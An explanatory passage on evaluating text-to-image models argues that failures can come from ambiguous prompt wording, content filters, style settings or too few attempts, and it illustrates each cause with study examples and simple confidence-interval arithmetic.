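Inferring a missing ability from a failed prompt can also be a mistake, because the prompt may be ambiguous. When Castillo asked for an animal riding a "plane", models often drew the animal standing on a flat surface, which is a plane in the geometrical sense. A second AI model found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane pictures, although it found one in every picture for the other five vehicles. Castillo wrote that he should have used "airplane". Someone who had tested only "a cat riding a plane" might have concluded that the models couldn't draw aircraft.

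It isn't always clear whether a failure comes from the prompt's wording or the model. *T2I-Copilot* (2025) describes a prompt about a Mustang galloping across a field, for which two image models drew a Ford. "Mustang" is ambiguous, but "galloping" indicates a horse, so the models misinterpreted the prompt, though they might still be able to draw horses well.

Lei and colleagues measured the effect of wording by replacing the names of key objects or features with descriptions. All ten models they tested this way scored higher, but only by 0.01 to 0.09 points out of 1. Wording therefore caused some of the failures on their altered scenarios, but probably not most of them.

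Content filters can also cause failures. The researchers who reversed the tiger and the rabbit had to revise 15 prompts because the reversed versions triggered policy warnings from DALL-E 3. A blocked prompt leaves a customer without a picture, but it doesn't show whether the model could have drawn it. The same researchers found that DALL-E 3 matched reversed prompts more often with its "vivid" style setting than with its "natural" one, so the wrong setting can also look like a lack of ability.

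When people are overconfident that a model can't do something, it is probably most often because they tried too few times. A model that succeeds 20% of the time fails three attempts in a row about half the time. DALL-E 3 drew no acceptable llama in ten attempts, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate on that prompt runs from zero to 31%. Surge would have needed 72 failures in a row to bring the upper end below 5%.

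A tester who suspects one of these causes can reword the prompt, change the setting or generate more pictures. It's only fair to do the same for some prompts the model passed, since a pass can also depend on lucky wording.
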